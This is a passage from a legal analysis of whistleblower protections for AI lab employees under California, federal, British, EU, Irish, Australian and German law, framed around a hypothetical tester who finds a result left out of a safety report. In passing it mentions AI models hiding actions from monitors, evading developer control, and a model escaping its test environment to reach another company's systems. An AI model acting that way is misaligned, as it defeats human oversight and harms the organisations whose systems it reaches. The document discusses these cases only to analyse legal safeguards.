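SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, narrows that gap for a small group of people. The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its whistleblower chapter protects "covered employees", who are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This probably includes an engineer who runs tests for dangerous capabilities, but probably not one who came across the result on a shared dashboard while working on something else.

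An early draft of the bill also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, and LawAI considered that coverage close to ideal. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the removal of contractors among the later amendments.

A covered employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the issue. The list omits the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though SB 53 requires that office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. If Ana warned the office about a danger without suspecting a violation, SB 53 would not clearly protect her. If she suspected a violation, § 1102.5 would protect her, because the office is a government agency.

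The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things about the developer. Either it has violated SB 53's own transparency rules, or its activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. All the harm must come from a single incident in which a model does at least one of the following:

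- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere does not count, and neither does a fall in the value of shares.

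Some frightening results fall outside this definition. LawAI imagined a model that gives excellent guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. Such attacks could kill hundreds of people, but conventional explosives are not on the list. The cyberattack model in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical would be a hard case because they put the damage at tens of millions of dollars and a person would be directing the attacks.

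If Ana's missing result showed the model hiding its actions from a monitoring system, this might count as evading the developer's control. She would still need a reasonable basis for thinking that it could contribute to dozens of casualties or a billion dollars of damage in one incident. She wanted an outside expert for this kind of judgement.

### Contracts and the anonymous channel

SB 53 is stricter about contracts than § 1102.5, which bars any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents protected reports. The draft of SB 53 used the same wording, and LawAI warned that this probably would not cover a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) written for one individual. The final law adds the word "contract". A frontier developer may not enter into or enforce a contract that stops a covered employee from making disclosures protected by SB 53, and it may not enter into one that stops her from making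 disclosures protected by § 1102.5. Neither rule affects the parts of an NDA that forbid her to talk to a friend or an academic.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that the information shows a catastrophic danger or a breach of the transparency rules. Good faith is an easier standard to meet than the "reasonable cause" that a protected disclosure requires. The company must update her every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

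The channel is for reports, so it doesn't help someone who only wants an opinion. It also can't hide Ana's identity if only six people know about the test. But the company has to tell covered employees about their rights, through a notice in the workplace or a written notice each year, so they don't have to ask where to go. Even Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credited the law for this.

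If the company retaliates, a covered employee can sue. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. She can ask the court to order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and the court must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from speaking up. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her lawyer's fees. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year on covered employees' reports, which should give the first official indication of how many people use the law.

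### Did leaving out the result break the law?

When Bullock and Arnold wrote in mid-2025, it was hard to name a law that a selective safety report would clearly break. SB 53 has made it easier to name one when the report comes from one of the largest labs. When such a lab releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its safety framework and their results. Frontier developers of any size may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation.

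Ana should therefore find out which kind of test produced the missing result. If the test was part of a catastrophic-risk assessment under the company's framework, the company had to summarise the assessment's results. A summary can leave out a routine run without misleading anyone, but leaving out the worst result is harder to defend. If the test measured something else, such as political bias, these rules don't require the company to publish anything about it.

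The company may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe and justify the redaction in the published version, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full information for five years. Ana can look for this explanation in the public report without asking anyone. If she finds none, the company will have more trouble claiming that the missing information was redacted.

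These duties matter even if Ana is not a covered employee, because SB 53 preserves the right of other employees to report violations under § 1102.5. Tech Policy Press describes SB 53 as protecting safety disclosures only where the risk reaches the catastrophic threshold. That is true of warnings about danger, but an employee who reports a misleading statement doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is likely, only that the statement concerns catastrophic risk.

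### Misled investors

A selective safety report could also break federal securities law. *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*, a guide from the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, says that AI employees can tell the SEC about discrepancies between a company's public statements and its internal reality. An employee can report anonymously through a lawyer. If the information leads to penalties of at least $1 million, she can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. The firm adds that the SEC's whistleblower programme may cover a private company that has filed a Form D, the notice for certain share offerings not registered with the SEC.

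The firm earns money from such cases, and its list is too broad. It includes "underlying safety concerns" that might interest any federal agency, but a danger becomes a securities matter only if the company misled investors about it. Failing to mention the danger may not be enough. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission does not violate the part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule that deals with misleading statements. The omission must make something the company did say misleading. A report that claimed to give every result of a certain test, but left out the worst one, would come much closer to fraud than a report that offered a selection. The result would also have to matter to investors, which is easier to show if customers would have refused to buy the model because of it.

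Protection against retaliation again depends on whom the employee told. The Dodd-Frank Act, which created the reward programme, protects an employee only if she reported to the SEC before the company retaliated, as the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects reports to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress, but it applies mainly to publicly traded companies. Neither act protects an employee for asking an academic whether investors have been misled.

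### Talking to co-workers

The National Labor Relations Act is the closest American law comes to protecting private conversations between peers. Section 7 gives most private-sector employees, with or without a union, the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", which includes discussing pay and working conditions with each other and trying to improve them. People the act classifies as supervisors do not have this right.

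Staff at a lab could rely on the National Labor Relations Act to compare their exit agreements, to complain that testers get too little time before a release, or to ask together for a clearer whistleblowing policy. A conversation about whether a model is dangerous is less clearly protected, because it concerns the product. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes. The technicians were in a contract dispute at the time, but the leaflets did not mention it.

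Ana would have a stronger claim if she connected the missing result to her colleagues' work. She might ask, "Are we all expected to put our names to reports that leave out our results?" That question is at least partly about working conditions. The act would help her much less if she complained only on her own behalf or sent the result to somebody outside the company.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, frontier AI laws that take effect in January 2027, seem to matter less to whistleblowers than California's SB 53 does. The RAISE Act appears to have no whistleblower section, and it is unclear whether SB 315 adds any protection of its own. But both states already had general whistleblower statutes that cover warnings about danger.

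Illinois law, as quoted by LawAI, protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Section 740 of New York's Labor Law has a similar test for reports to a supervisor or a public body, but usually requires the employee to try to alert the employer before reporting outside the company. Ana would be better protected in Chicago than in San Francisco if she couldn't name a law that her company had broken.

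Other states have considered AI-specific rules. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a bill introduced in January, combined whistleblower protections with a ban on misleading statements about AI risks.

### Violation or danger?

A test based on violations lets employers see in advance which reports they may not punish, and it lets a court compare what the employee reported with a written rule. It also makes it harder to turn an ordinary disagreement about product design into a legal claim.

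It works badly where lawmakers have not yet written the rules. Bullock and Arnold compare AI with file sharing. When Napster, an early music-sharing service, appeared in 1999, nobody could be sure whether it was legal. By the time courts had settled that, new services with slightly different technology had replaced it. The Supreme Court did not rule against those until 2005, whereas an AI model can become obsolete in a few months.

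The alternative test protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. It has covered federal employees for decades. Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told *The Washington Post* in 2003 that staff shortages were making parks and a busy parkway less safe. The government dismissed her. A federal appeals court reviewing her case said that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. The board that hears federal employment disputes ordered her reinstatement in 2011.

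Chambers could point to fewer patrols and more accidents, but lab employees often have to predict what a new model will do. Bullock and Arnold expect the danger test to exclude highly speculative fears. Ana might meet the test if the missing result showed that a model already on sale could evade the monitors its customers rely on. She probably could not meet it if she feared only that a future model might evade them.

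The wording of SB 53 resembles the danger test, but its catastrophic threshold makes it much harder to meet. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Tech Policy Press, it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. Under SB 53 the employee would have needed reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, whereas a credible prediction that the model would break into another company's systems might have met the danger test.

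### The bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would create the first federal whistleblower protection specifically for people who work on AI. It would cover reports, made inside the company or to the government, of federal law violations and of a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses, which the bill defines as lapses that could let someone acquire the technology "by theft or other means".

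The words about failing to respond are important for Ana. The missing result might suggest that the company ignored a danger, but the company could answer that it had fixed the problem and chosen not to publish the result, so she would need to know something about what happened after the test.

A whistleblower who proved retaliation could get her job back and recover lost pay, damages and legal fees, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Her employer could not use an NDA, a non-disparagement clause or an arbitration agreement to take these rights away.

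The bill has not become law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Tech Policy Press thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, but there had been no vote by late August. Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December, so a lab employee who wants to rely on the amendment would need to check whether the final text includes it.

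Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act in June as a discussion draft, to get comments before introducing a bill. In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan promised that it would turn the leading state rules against retaliation into national ones. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, objected that the draft protected only reports of federal law violations, which § 1102.5 already covers for most of the people concerned. Bullock called the lack of effective protection "a serious defect", but noted that Trahan's office had signalled it might fix this.

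On 23 July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill they had developed as part of the same framework. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill's safety reports, audits and incident reporting, but mentions no whistleblower protections. The House sent the bill to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As of mid-September, none of the AI bills approved by House committees had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

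A federal law could also leave employees with less to report. The June draft would have overridden for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Transparency International U.S. (2025) had already argued, in a joint letter with other groups, that Congress should not trade state AI laws for whistleblower protection, because the concerns employees raised "would no longer be violations of a law". This objection is strong against a bill that removes state rules without replacing them, but weaker against one that substitutes equivalent federal duties, since § 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law. The danger test would avoid most of the problem because it doesn't depend on any other law.

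### What critics would add

Even supporters of Grassley's bill find gaps in it, such as its lack of protection for unpaid testers. Labs invite outside researchers to attack their models to find flaws, and a lab can cut off their access if it dislikes what they find. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) would extend the bill to everyone who has access to a system under a written agreement.

Many lab employees hold shares that they can sell only when the company arranges a sale. If an employee loses those shares in retaliation for whistleblowing, a court might treat their value as too speculative to compensate, according to Tech Policy Press. One sentence in the law naming the loss of equity as a form of retaliation would remove the doubt.

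In addition to compensation, AIWI wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for individuals and up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue for organisations. As written, the bill would cost a company money only if a whistleblower sued and won, and a large lab might accept that expense to keep employees silent.

AIWI would forbid retaliation against a person who lawfully assists somebody else's disclosure, which is a less prominent proposal but the most useful one for someone seeking advice. If a colleague helped Ana work out what the result meant and she then reported it, the company could not punish the colleague for helping. The proposal would not protect a conversation that ended with Ana deciding to report nothing.

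AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, co-wrote the Tech Policy Press article, so these criticisms come from a small group of advocates. The gap for unpaid testers is clear without relying on their claims, because a law that covers only paid workers excludes people who find flaws without pay.

### Should outside experts and journalists count?

Grassley's bill would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. The main arguments for this limit concern trade secrets and security. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights and research methods by hiring an employee who had access to them. Labs would then have less reason to invest in research. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. LawAI suggests that if lawmakers are worried about this,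 they can protect only reports to a government office that can handle secrets safely.

That solution works only if the office understands the report and is willing to act on it. Bullock, who supports the limit, gives reasons to doubt both. He argues that the federal government needs more technical expertise on AI and cannot build it in a matter of months. He also notes that the Commerce Secretary, whose department would run the system under the June draft, has generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety. In June 2026 the same department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw a model. The government was willing to act then, but in Bullock's account it had been caught by surprise and had to improvise.

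The arguments for secrecy are convincing for disclosures to newspapers and rival labs, but much weaker for a disclosure to one independent expert who has agreed to keep the conversation confidential. Congress could extend the trade-secret immunity to approved technical advisers and bind them to confidentiality, as lawyers already are. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) provides for licensed organisations to assess the safety practices of the biggest developers. People in those organisations would be natural candidates for advisers, because their work would already require them to understand test results like Ana's and handle confidential material.

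Whether to protect disclosures to the press is a harder question. A journalist can put pressure on a company when regulators won't, but cannot undo publication if the employee was wrong. The "Right to Warn" letter proposed protecting people who publish confidential information about risks, but only after other processes have failed. This would give the government or an independent body a chance to act while preserving the threat of publicity. Somebody would still have to decide whether a process had failed or was just slow, which can be hard to tell.

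### Public criticism after leaving a lab

According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. His warning was probably not a protected disclosure, because Section 1102.5 and SB 53 do not protect warnings to the general public.

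Coxon may not have needed protection. A person who has resigned has no job to lose, and the opinion that a company is behaving irresponsibly doesn't have to reveal anything confidential. A non-disparagement clause could still forbid expressing that opinion, but Anthropic had given up its standard ones in 2024.

Someone still employed at a lab would take a bigger risk by saying the same things. California's Labor Code bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which might help an engineer who campaigns for an AI safety law but would probably do less for one who only calls her own company reckless.

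Such warnings can matter even when they contain no inside information. On 16 September, ten House members from both parties urged House leaders to act quickly on AI. They did so after the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings that followed from leaders and researchers at prominent AI companies, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

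If a departing researcher supported the same criticism with an unpublished test result, outsiders could check part of the criticism, which they cannot do with a general warning. But the researcher would be disclosing confidential information to people whom neither California statute lists as recipients, and the company could sue for breach of contract. The researcher could instead publish the opinion and give the result only to the Attorney General. The law might protect that disclosure to the Attorney General, depending on what the result revealed, but protection is less certain for former employees than for current ones.

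### Which of Ana's reports would be protected

Ana's legal protection depends on whether she has reasonable cause to believe that the omission broke a law, such as SB 53's ban on misleading statements. If she fears a danger but doesn't suspect a violation, she has to rely on SB 53's whistleblower chapter, which protects her only if she is a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic.

| Whom Ana tells | If she reasonably suspects a violation | If she fears only a catastrophic danger |
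|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Protected if she is a covered employee |
| A compliance officer who can investigate | Protected | Protected if she and the officer are both covered employees |
| The California Attorney General | Protected | Protected if she is a covered employee |
| The Office of Emergency Services | Protected | Not clearly protected |
| The SEC | Protected | Protected if she is a covered employee |
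| A colleague with no authority over the matter | Not protected as whistleblowing, though labour law may help | Not protected as whistleblowing, though labour law may help |
| Her friend, the academic or a journalist | Not protected | Not protected |

Her safest option would be a short written report to the Attorney General or her manager. It would identify the published safety report, describe the missing result without explaining how the model works, and say why she thinks the omission may have misled the public about a catastrophic risk. She wouldn't have to prove this. If she first sent the same message to the academic to ask whether she was right, neither California statute would protect that message, and the company could dismiss her for sending it.

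## How British, European and Australian law treat advice-seeking

In California, privilege and the trade-secret immunity cover what Ana tells her lawyer, but neither stops her employer from dismissing her for consulting one. Britain, Ireland and Australia go further and treat a request for legal advice as a protected disclosure in its own right. The European Union promises potential whistleblowers free advice but protects them from retaliation only after they report something. None of these systems gives employees a general right to consult an independent engineer, so they would help Ana much more in consulting a lawyer than in consulting the academic.

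### What qualifies in Britain

The British rules are in Part IVA of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, which Parliament added in 1998. The worker's information must be of a kind that qualifies, and she must disclose it to the right person or in the right circumstances. Under section 43B, information qualifies if she reasonably believes that disclosing it is in the public interest and that it tends to show at least one of the following:

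- a criminal offence
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to the health or safety of any individual
- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of information about any of these

The problem can have already happened, be happening now or be likely to happen. An April 2026 amendment added sexual harassment to the list, according to the UK government's *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers factsheet*.

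Ana could rely on the danger to health or safety without naming a law that her company had broken. Danger to one person is enough, which is far below SB 53's catastrophic threshold. Concealment may fit her case even better, because the omission qualifies if somebody deliberately hid the missing result and that result suggests the model endangers people.

A worker would still have to connect the result to somebody getting hurt. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about legal obligations, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" as meaning more probable than not. If a tribunal read the safety provision the same way, a worker who feared a small chance of an enormous disaster might not qualify for protection.

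A bare question may not qualify either, because section 43B covers a "disclosure of information". In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a statement needs enough specific facts to be capable of showing one of the listed problems. "We left out a test in which the model hid its actions from the monitor" might be specific enough, but "Is it normal to leave out a test result?" would not be. An abstracted question therefore gets no protection, though Ana also needs less because it reveals so little.

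### Asking a British lawyer

Section 43D protects a qualifying disclosure made "in the course of obtaining legal advice". Ana does not have to believe her allegation is substantially true or tell her employer first. If the company dismisses her for telling a solicitor, she can claim unfair dismissal even if she has only just started the job, and the law does not cap her compensation.

Section 43J voids any agreement between a worker and her employer to the extent that it would stop her from making a protected disclosure. An NDA therefore cannot bar her from giving qualifying information to a lawyer. American law doesn't guarantee this for information that isn't a trade secret. Section 43J also applies to exit agreements. It would override the ban on criticism in Google DeepMind's London contracts if a researcher made a protected disclosure, but not if she only expressed a low opinion of Google.

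If Ana's information doesn't qualify, neither section protects her, though the solicitor must still keep what she says confidential. Section 43B also excludes any disclosure that is a criminal offence, which could affect lab staff who handle government secrets.

Section 43D might also help Ana with her technical question. Its heading refers to a legal adviser, but its text does not limit who may hear the disclosure. If her solicitor needed an engineer to interpret the test result, Ana could argue that telling the engineer was part of obtaining legal advice. English privilege is narrower, because it generally protects exchanges with outside experts only when litigation is in prospect. The law might therefore stop the company from dismissing her over that conversation but let it demand a record of what she said.

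### Regulators, academics and the press

Ana can take qualifying information to her employer without meeting any further condition. Under section 43C, using an outside channel the employer has authorised counts as telling the employer. A lab could therefore make independent advice much safer for its London staff by naming an outside expert in its whistleblowing policy.

Section 43F covers disclosures to regulators and others on a government list of "prescribed" persons. Ana must reasonably believe that the matter falls within that person's remit and that her information and any allegation are substantially true. Britain has no dedicated AI regulator, so she would need to find an existing body whose remit fits, such as the Health and Safety Executive for dangers to the public from work activities.

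Section 43G covers everyone else, including the academic and the journalist. Ana must again believe that what she says is substantially true. She must not be acting for personal gain, and it must be reasonable for her to make the disclosure. At least one of these conditions must also apply:

- she reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she tells it or a prescribed person
- there is no prescribed person for the matter, and she reasonably believes that someone is likely to hide or destroy the evidence if she tells her employer
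- she has already told her employer or a prescribed person much the same thing

Section 43H removes this last set of conditions if the failure is "exceptionally serious". The other requirements remain, and a tribunal must pay particular attention to whom she told.

Unlike the two California statutes, sections 43G and 43H offer a route to an outsider, but they are better suited to reporting wrongdoing than to asking for advice. Ana wants to ask the academic because she doesn't know whether her suspicion is right, but the law requires her to believe that it is. She could reduce this problem by stating only facts she is sure of, such as the test's outcome and its absence from the report, without alleging a cover-up. A tribunal would probably also find it more reasonable to tell one academic who had promised confidentiality than to tell a newspaper.

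### Protect's advice line

Protect, which was called Public Concern at Work until 2018, runs a free, confidential advice line for workers. Its advisers discuss whether a concern qualifies, whom to tell and how to word it.

Protect's advice line relies on section 43D of the Employment Rights Act, although the Act does not mention Protect or any other charity. Its advisers give legal advice under the supervision of lawyers, so a worker who describes a qualifying concern to them should have the same protection as one who pays a solicitor. That protection would be doubtful for a caller who wanted only sympathy or an opinion on a technical result.

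Psst and the other American services also offer free legal advice, but no statute like section 43D forbids employers to punish people for using them. Protect's advisers specialise in whistleblowing rather than AI, so Ana would still need an expert to interpret the test. Protect also sells training and advice to employers, so she might want to ask whether her company is a customer.

### Australia and Ireland

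Australia protects an unsure employee more clearly. Section 1317AA(3) of its Corporations Act 2001 protects a disclosure made to a legal practitioner to get legal advice or representation about the act's whistleblower provisions. The employee doesn't need reasonable grounds to suspect misconduct or another problem the act lists, as she would if she went to the company or a regulator, so she is protected even if the lawyer concludes that she has nothing to report. Her employer may not punish her for the disclosure or enforce a contract against her because of it.

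But the purpose is narrower than in Britain. An employee who asks only about negotiating better severance is not asking about the whistleblower provisions. She would be wise to ask first whether those provisions protect her, and to have the lawyer record the question.

Ireland extends the British approach to more advisers. Section 9 of the *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* covers workers who obtain legal advice from a barrister, a solicitor, a trade union official, or an official of certain other bodies that can negotiate pay and conditions without a union's licence. An employee at a lab's Dublin office could therefore take a concern to a union official who knew the industry and might have heard similar concerns from her colleagues.

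She would still have to be seeking legal advice, which can include advice on the act itself. The law would protect her from retaliation for talking to a union official, but the official probably could not offer a lawyer's privilege either, so a court might order the official to reveal what she said.

### The EU's right to advice

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) sets minimum standards that each member state implements through its own law. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the directive for AI insiders, report that every member state had adopted such a law by July 2025. They add that the European Commission had found shortcomings in several of those laws, so an employee should check the national version.

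Article 20 requires member states to provide free, independent advice on reporting procedures, remedies and protection against retaliation. Under Article 13, the authorities that receive reports must publish information about confidential advice for people "contemplating reporting". California and the federal government offer lab employees no comparable right. The advice required by Article 20 concerns law and procedure, so a member state can comply without employing anyone who understands Ana's test result.

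The directive provides a right to advice but does not itself protect people for seeking it. Article 6 protects people who have reported inside the company or to an authority, or who have made a public disclosure. The directive also defines retaliation as a response to one of those acts. If a company dismissed Ana for phoning an advice service before she had reported anything, she would have to rely on other national laws. Article 3 preserves national rules that let workers consult their unions or representatives and protect them for doing so.

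The directive protects some advisers more explicitly. It defines a "facilitator" as a natural person who confidentially helps someone through the reporting process in a work-related context. An employer may not retaliate against a facilitator, or against the whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who could suffer at work because of the report. AIWI wants Congress to adopt similar protection. A colleague who explained the test result to Ana could qualify as a facilitator if Ana then reported it, but the colleague's position is unclear if Ana decided not to. Her friend outside the industry probably doesn't qualify. Koivula and Koch point out that an organisation doesn't qualify, so Third Opinion is not a facilitator even though its server is in Germany.

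### From a report to the press

An EU whistleblower can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. Whoever receives the report must normally acknowledge it within seven days and respond within three months after that. An authority can take up to six months to respond in justified cases.

Article 15 normally protects a whistleblower who goes public only if she has already reported to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action by the deadline. An unanswered internal report is not normally enough, although Koivula and Koch suggest that it is. The whistleblower can go public immediately if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can also do so if she reasonably expects that an authority would do little or that reporting to it would bring retaliation.

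She does not break any secrecy rule if she reasonably believes that disclosing the information is necessary to reveal a breach. This protection covers trade secrets as well as ordinary confidential information, and Article 24 prevents an employer from removing it through a contract or arbitration agreement. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information unless obtaining it was a separate crime. An employee who had copied one relevant test log would be in a stronger position than Loftus or Erhart was in the American courts. The authority may use any trade secrets in her report only as needed to follow up.

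None of this would protect Ana if she told the academic a trade secret in private, because that conversation is neither a report through an official channel nor a public disclosure. The directive also covers only suspected breaches of EU law in certain areas, including product safety and data protection, and conduct that defeats the purpose of those laws, so it doesn't cover a danger that involves neither.

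### The AI Act and the AI Office's reporting tool

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the act. The Commission opened a channel for these reports before the directive's protection against retaliation began. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* covered the launch in November 2025 and quoted a warning that this protection would start only on 2 August 2026. Until then, employees had to rely mainly on confidentiality. According to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, Karl Koch argued that product safety rules might already protect some of them.

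The EU amended the AI Act just before that date. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the changes took effect on 27 July and postponed duties for high-risk AI systems. They did not postpone the rules on general-purpose models, which include the models behind chatbots, or the AI Office's powers to enforce those rules. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended act, shows no change to Article 87. Protection therefore appears to have begun on 2 August as planned.

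Germany acted a few days earlier. A law published in the federal gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), added breaches of the AI Act to the national whistleblower statute from 29 July. Koivula and Koch expected that some countries might be slower. An employee in one of them might have to argue that Article 87 protects her even though national law doesn't yet mention the AI Act.

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, runs the reporting channel. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says that people with a professional connection to a model's provider can report anonymously, in any EU language, and attach documents. The office can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who sent the report. The general public has a separate complaint form, which requires a name and contact details, according to the Commission's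 *AI Act Complaints Tool*. An employee who used that form by mistake would have to identify herself.

The AI Office does not offer opinions to people who are still deciding whether to report. Once someone reports, the office should confirm receipt within seven working days and state within 14 whether it is competent to handle the case, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It should give feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

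Article 6 of the directive protects reports to EU bodies on the same conditions as reports to national ones, although Koivula and Koch thought that reporting through a national authority would probably give the strongest protection. The Commission also has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so going directly to the AI Office seems sensible for a concern like Ana's.

It is harder to judge whether Ana's company broke the AI Act. The act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies that have signed its code of practice also send the AI Office a report on those risks, which can contain more than the public version. The company may have left the result out of its published report but given it to the office. Ana might not know whether it did, but the office could check its files.

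### Ana in London

Suppose Ana transfers to her company's London office on a British contract. She could call Protect or a solicitor, describe the missing result, and explain why she thinks it shows that somebody concealed a danger. If that belief was reasonable, the company could not lawfully dismiss her for the call, and her NDA could not forbid it. She would not have to find a breach of SB 53 or prove that she was a "covered employee".

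The EU's AI Office would be a riskier choice for an employee in London, because it is not a prescribed person under British law. Unless her employer had authorised staff to report there, she would have to meet the stricter conditions for telling an outsider.

Ordinary employment law would help her too. British employers generally need a fair reason to dismiss anyone with two years' service, and Parliament has reduced that period to six months, effective January 2027. Sharing confidential information with the academic could still be a fair reason to dismiss her if the disclosure wasn't protected.

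### Ana in Berlin

In Berlin, Ana could get free advice before reporting. According to Koivula and Koch, the Federal Office of Justice advises people on protection against reprisals before they make a report, and the nonprofit Whistleblower-Netzwerk offers legal advice and psychological support. German lawyers commit a crime if they reveal a client's secrets without authority. Germany's whistleblower statute does not treat consulting a lawyer as a report, but section 612a of the Civil Code bars employers from penalising staff for lawfully exercising their rights, which should cover Ana asking a lawyer about her own position.

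She could also approach the works council, which German employees elect to represent them, if her office has one. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 allows workers to disclose a trade secret to their representatives when the representatives need it to do their job. This exception would be a better basis for discussing how the company treats its testers than for asking whether a model is dangerous.

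An AI lab employee in Germany could not rely on Britain's broad danger test, because German whistleblower law generally requires a suspected breach of a legal rule. A July 2026 proposal in the Bundestag lobby register would extend the law to other serious misconduct. Human rights law may fill part of this gap. In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had violated a Berlin nurse's right to free speech by letting her employer dismiss her after she publicly alleged poor care and filed a criminal complaint. The court weighed the public interest in her information against the harm to her employer, and considered whether she had any other effective way to raise the problem.

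| Whom Ana tells | London | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Her own lawyer | Protected if the information qualifies | Confidential, with protection from general employment law |
| Her employer | Protected if the information qualifies | Protected if she reasonably suspects a relevant breach |
| The AI Office | Protected only under the conditions for outsiders | Protected if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act |
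| The academic, in private | Protected only under the conditions for outsiders | Not protected as whistleblowing |
| A journalist | As for the academic, but harder to justify | Protected only if she meets the conditions for going public |

### When the job crosses borders

Many lab employees in Europe work for an American parent company, and some have American contracts. Koivula and Koch write that the directive covers people who work in the EU on a non-EU contract, and people outside the EU whose contract is under EU law. No article in the directive settles either point.

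Their view is stronger for employees in the EU. Under the EU's general rules on employment contracts, choosing a foreign law cannot deprive an employee of the mandatory protections of the country whose law would otherwise apply, usually the one where she works. Britain kept a similar rule after leaving the EU. Elsewhere, the answer depends more on how far each country's whistleblower law reaches.

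Section 43B of the British law applies wherever the wrongdoing happened and whichever country's law governs it, so Ana could make a disclosure in London about a decision taken in San Francisco. But in *Lawson v Serco* (2006), the House of Lords held that the right not to be unfairly dismissed normally covers people who work in Great Britain, with limited exceptions for those abroad. An engineer who spends a month in London and then returns to California may not be able to rely on that right.

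The risk is greatest if Ana stays in California and reports a breach of the AI Act to the EU's AI Office. The Office may welcome her information, but Section 1102.5 covers only violations of American law, and neither SB 53 nor the federal trade-secret immunity covers reports to foreign regulators. If Ana also suspected a violation of California law, she could report that to the Attorney General and ask her lawyer what, if anything, she could safely send to the AI Office.

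## OpenAI's dismissals of safety researchers in 2024 and 2026

The laws described so far do little to protect an employee who takes a technical question to an outside expert. Some lab employees consult outside experts as part of their work, and they can lose their jobs over it. Since 2024 OpenAI has dismissed at least four people whom it accused of mishandling information. Three of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, say the company objected to their contact with outsiders. The fourth, Jasmine Wang, says OpenAI gave her a different reason.

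### Aschenbrenner's planning document

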